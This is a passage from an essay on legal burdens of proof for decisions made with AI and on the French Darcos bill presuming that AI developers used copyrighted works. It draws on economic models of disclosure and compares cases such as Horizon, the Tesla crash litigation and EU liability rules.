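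Dye's formula shows why the presumption should run against the agency. If 4% of agencies lack records, a tribunal should put the quality of a silent agency's decision at about 0.17. If 90% of applicants have no way of getting evidence, an applicant's silence should move the estimate only from 0.50 to about 0.51 in the agency's favour.

The arbitrator has to know which party is likely to be better informed, and with AI that isn't always the deployer. An agency may have bought its tool from a developer that keeps the test results. The Canadian visa officer testified that she did not know what Chinook's risk indicators were. An agency that bears the burden may honestly answer that it doesn't know. The burden could still help indirectly if it led agencies to insist on access to test results before buying.

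Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier's *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (1997) concentrates on the cost of producing evidence. The side with the burden has to pay for evidence, but will do so only when the evidence supports its case. Suppose there are 1,000 disputes over refused allowances, and the evidence would support the applicant in 100 of them. An expert costs an applicant €5,000, while the agency can retrieve a log for €200. If applicants bear the burden, the 100 with good cases spend €500,000 in total. If the agency bears it, the total is €180,000, spent on the 900 cases in which the agency was right. Putting the burden on the agency is therefore cheaper, even though the agency is usually right.

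If the agency's records are so scattered that each search costs €2,000, the total rises to €1.8 million and the burden should go back to the applicants. To avoid rewarding bad record-keeping, a court should probably use the cost of searching a well-kept archive instead. A more serious problem is that Hay and Spier assume either side can obtain decisive evidence if it pays enough, while the housing applicant cannot buy the agency's log at all.

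In *Burden of Proof* (2012), Louis Kaplow objects to choosing a standard of proof only by which side is more likely to be right, because the standard also affects how people behave before any dispute. A low standard deters more harmful conduct, but it also discourages harmless and useful conduct that might look harmful in court. If the housing agency loses every case in which it can't explain its tool, it may give up the tool even if it makes fewer mistakes than the agency's officials do, or it may keep using the tool and stop mentioning it.

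To find the best standard under Kaplow's approach, a lawmaker would need to know how many uses of AI are harmful, how often they lead to claims and how deployers would react. For most decisions made with AI, nobody has these figures. The deterrent effect is also weak if applicants rarely discover that an agency used AI.

*Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), by Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, proposes that courts sometimes fill a gap in a contract with a term the better-informed party dislikes, so that this party has a reason to raise the subject before signing. Ayres and Gertner call such a term a penalty default. Their best-known example is *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), in which a carrier delivered a broken mill shaft late but did not have to pay for the miller's lost profits, which it could not have foreseen. Under this rule, a miller who wants his lost profits covered has to tell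 the carrier that his mill will stand idle, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

A penalty default for the housing agency might treat every refusal as automated unless the letter explained what the official had done. The agency would probably add a sentence to every letter saying that an official had considered the application with the help of digital tools. The miller's warning is useful because most millers have no reason to give it, whereas an agency loses nothing by sending its sentence to everyone. The applicant can't negotiate or take her application to another agency, either. An advance statement is more useful if somebody can enforce it, as when UnitedHealth's written promise that clinicians would decide gave patients a claim for breach of contract.

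### The cases compared

| Case | Fact presumed | Who must speak | Cost of silence | Outside check | Information obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American federal rules | Officials followed procedure and gave their real reasons | The challenger | None for the agency | Leaks, records requests, auditors | The agency's file, usually with nothing about AI |
| Canadian visas | The officer considered all the evidence | The applicant | None, even after deletion | Almost none | The officer's reasons and testimony |
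| UnitedHealth | None | Patients, then the insurer under a court order | Possible penalties for disobeying the order | The patients' lawyers | Internal documents, but not the tool's code |
| European credit scores | None, but a score counts as the decision if the lender draws strongly on it | The credit agency | A breach of data protection law | A court or data protection authority | An explanation of the score |
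| Horizon prosecutions | The computer worked | The defendant | None for the Post Office | An expert for 555 claimants, years later | Error logs, after hundreds of convictions |
| Tesla crash | None | The injured people | The other side's recovery costs and a damaging argument to the jury | A forensic copy of the car's data | The crash data, after more than five years |
| New EU product rules | A defect, if the manufacturer does not disclose | The manufacturer, after a plausible claim | The presumed defect | Experts, under national rules | No rulings yet |
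| Withdrawn EU liability rules | A breach of duty, if the defendant disobeyed a disclosure order | The defendant, after a plausible claim | The presumed breach | National courts | None, because the proposal failed |
| Offshore safety cases | The platform is unsafe | The operator | No permission to operate | The regulator and its inspectors | A written account of the major hazards |
| Frontier AI risk reports | None | The developer, largely by choice | Small | METR and other evaluators | Public reports, some with redactions |

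The informed party disclosed little when it lost nothing by staying silent, as the models predict. But this is weak evidence for the models, because the best records in the table emerged without any presumption against the party that held them. The Horizon claimants had a litigation funder, and the plaintiffs in the Tesla case had the car's computer and a hacker who could read it. The new product rules will be the strongest test of a presumption, but no court has applied them.

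The offshore regime is the only one in the table that has long put every operator at a disadvantage for staying silent, and it produces a document for every installation. But somebody still has to check such documents. The Nimrod also had a safety case, and the Ministry of Defence accepted it unfinished. In Milgrom's terms, the seller had to disclose, but the buyer wasn't sceptical.

The timing of a record also affects how much a reader can trust it. Nobody produced Horizon's error logs or the Tesla's crash data with a lawsuit in mind, but a company writes an explanation of a credit score or a risk report for readers it wants to satisfy. If any answer can rebut a presumption, companies will tend to submit documents like these, since they can choose what to put in them. They have much less room to choose if only a complete log from the day of the decision counts as an answer.

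### Presuming that a developer used somebody's work

None of the presumptions in the table applies to the use of AI itself. In December 2025, French senators led by Laure Darcos proposed one that comes close, in a bill about the books, music and other protected works that developers use to train AI. The version the Senate adopted in April 2026, the Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), covers civil disputes. If some indication from an AI system's development, deployment or output makes it plausible that the provider used a protected work, the court presumes that it did unless the provider proves otherwise.

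The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, also advises parliament on bills. Its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026) found no constitutional obstacle to the bill and considered it compatible with EU law. The Conseil reasoned that only the provider has the details of how it built its system, and that it may be able to protect them as trade secrets. An indication could be an answer from the system, an expert's report, a scientific article, the provider's own public statements, or a fact that came out in a foreign lawsuit. A novelist might rely on a chatbot that recites a page of her book, or on documents that OpenAI had to disclose in New York.

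The bill presumes that the provider used the work, but not that it infringed copyright. European copyright law allows companies to copy lawfully accessible online material for data analysis unless the owner has opted out, so a provider that admits using the novel could still rely on this exception. The Conseil d'État also noticed that the original text would have covered only providers of finished systems. A small company that builds an app on somebody else's model may never have touched the training data. The adopted text also covers the model's provider, so the presumption can apply to the party that has the evidence.

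In Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), the lawyer Alexandre Rudoni objects that providers would have to prove that a particular work played no part in a model with billions of parameters, which he considers impossible. He also expects opportunistic lawsuits, because works of the same genre or period nearly always resemble one another. This second point is a reasonable warning about how judges might apply the bill, but the adopted text does not mention resemblance. It requires an indication that makes use plausible, and resemblance alone may not provide one, since two crime novels can both feature a drunken detective without either author having read the other.

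A provider can sometimes prove that it did not train a model on a particular work, because it can search its training data without interpreting the model. In the newspapers' lawsuit against OpenAI, as Cen and colleagues describe, the court seems to have settled on searching for six-word sequences from each article and for the newspapers' web addresses. These searches can miss an article that somebody paraphrased or republished on another website. But if a provider has kept all its training data and finds no trace of a novel, that is fairly good evidence that it did not train on the novel. A provider that has deleted the data can't run this search, so the presumption would give providers a strong reason to keep their data.

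The Conseil d'État suggests that a provider could ask for a court-appointed expert who would protect its trade secrets. Rudoni replies that the author could ask for the same expert without a presumption. He is right if the expert finds the answer. But if the data are gone or the search is inconclusive, the author loses unless there is a presumption, in which case the provider loses.

The bill might not produce much public information even if it works. According to the Sénat, its sponsors hope it will encourage providers and copyright holders to negotiate agreements. Authors might then be paid without anyone learning what a model's training data contained, just as an injured person may settle with a manufacturer before it discloses a log.

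The French Senate adopted the bill unanimously, but it has not become law. In June, the culture committee of the National Assembly, the lower house, left it unchanged (Assemblée nationale, *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels*, 2026). Members later filed 110 amendments. On 18 November, the committee voted for a compromise amendment (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, 2026). The next day, the full Assembly ran out of time before reaching the bill (Journal du Net, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*, 2026).

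The European Parliament (2026) asked the European Commission to propose a presumption with a different trigger, in a resolution passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*). The presumption would apply if a provider did not fully meet its transparency duties, which the Parliament thinks should include an itemised list of every protected work the provider used. This proposal is closer to the economists' models, because a provider could avoid the presumption by disclosing. It is also harsher, because a provider with an incomplete list might have to answer for works it never copied.

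The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) promised only to explore further ways for copyright holders to get information. Under the existing rules, large providers must publish a summary naming the top 10% of the web domains they collected data from. An author whose small website is not on the list cannot tell from it whether the provider copied the site, because the provider does not have to name every site it copied.

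### Why it is harder to presume use in a decision

A training dataset is finite, so a provider that has kept it can search it for a particular novel. There is no equivalent collection of everything an official might have consulted before refusing a housing allowance. The agency can show that it never bought a scoring tool, but it may be unable to show that the official did not paste the application into a chatbot on their own phone. An agency that used no AI has no AI records to produce, which puts it in the position of Dye's uninformed managers. Presuming that its silence means it used AI would penalise it for something it did not do.

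Suppose officials used AI in 300 of 1,000 refusals, and a tribunal presumes that they used it in all of them. Even if the agency can prove otherwise in 500 of the remaining 700 cases, the tribunal will wrongly find AI use in the other 200, which is two fifths of all its findings of AI use. To disprove AI use in more cases, the agency would have to record everything on its officials' screens, and perhaps ban phones from the office. That would be expensive, unpleasant for the staff, and would create another collection of sensitive data about applicants.

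A presumption is easier to rebut if it covers only one identified tool that the applicant has proved was running in the office. The agency then only has to show that nobody used that tool on her application. It can do this with an access log that records every use, just as a search of the training data can show that a novel is not in it. This narrower presumption would not cover an official who used a private chatbot.

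Presuming that the tool was used would also help the applicant less than the novelist. Copying a book may be unlawful in itself, so use is a large part of the novelist's claim. The applicant has to show at least that the tool influenced the refusal, and often that it was wrong. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), which Cen and colleagues also examined, the report prepared for sentencing included a risk score, so nobody had to presume that the court had received one. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence although the defendant could not examine how COMPAS, a commercial program, had calculated the score. The court thought it was enough that he could see the score, check its inputs and rely on earlier validation studies. It also required future reports to warn judges about the program's limits, including that no study had tested it on Wisconsin's population.

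Once the agency admits that it used a tool, it can dispute the tool's influence with evidence that the official decided independently and no longer has to prove a negative. For example, it can produce reliably timestamped notes that give the reasons for the refusal and were written before anybody opened the score. An official who read the file first could create that evidence in a few minutes.
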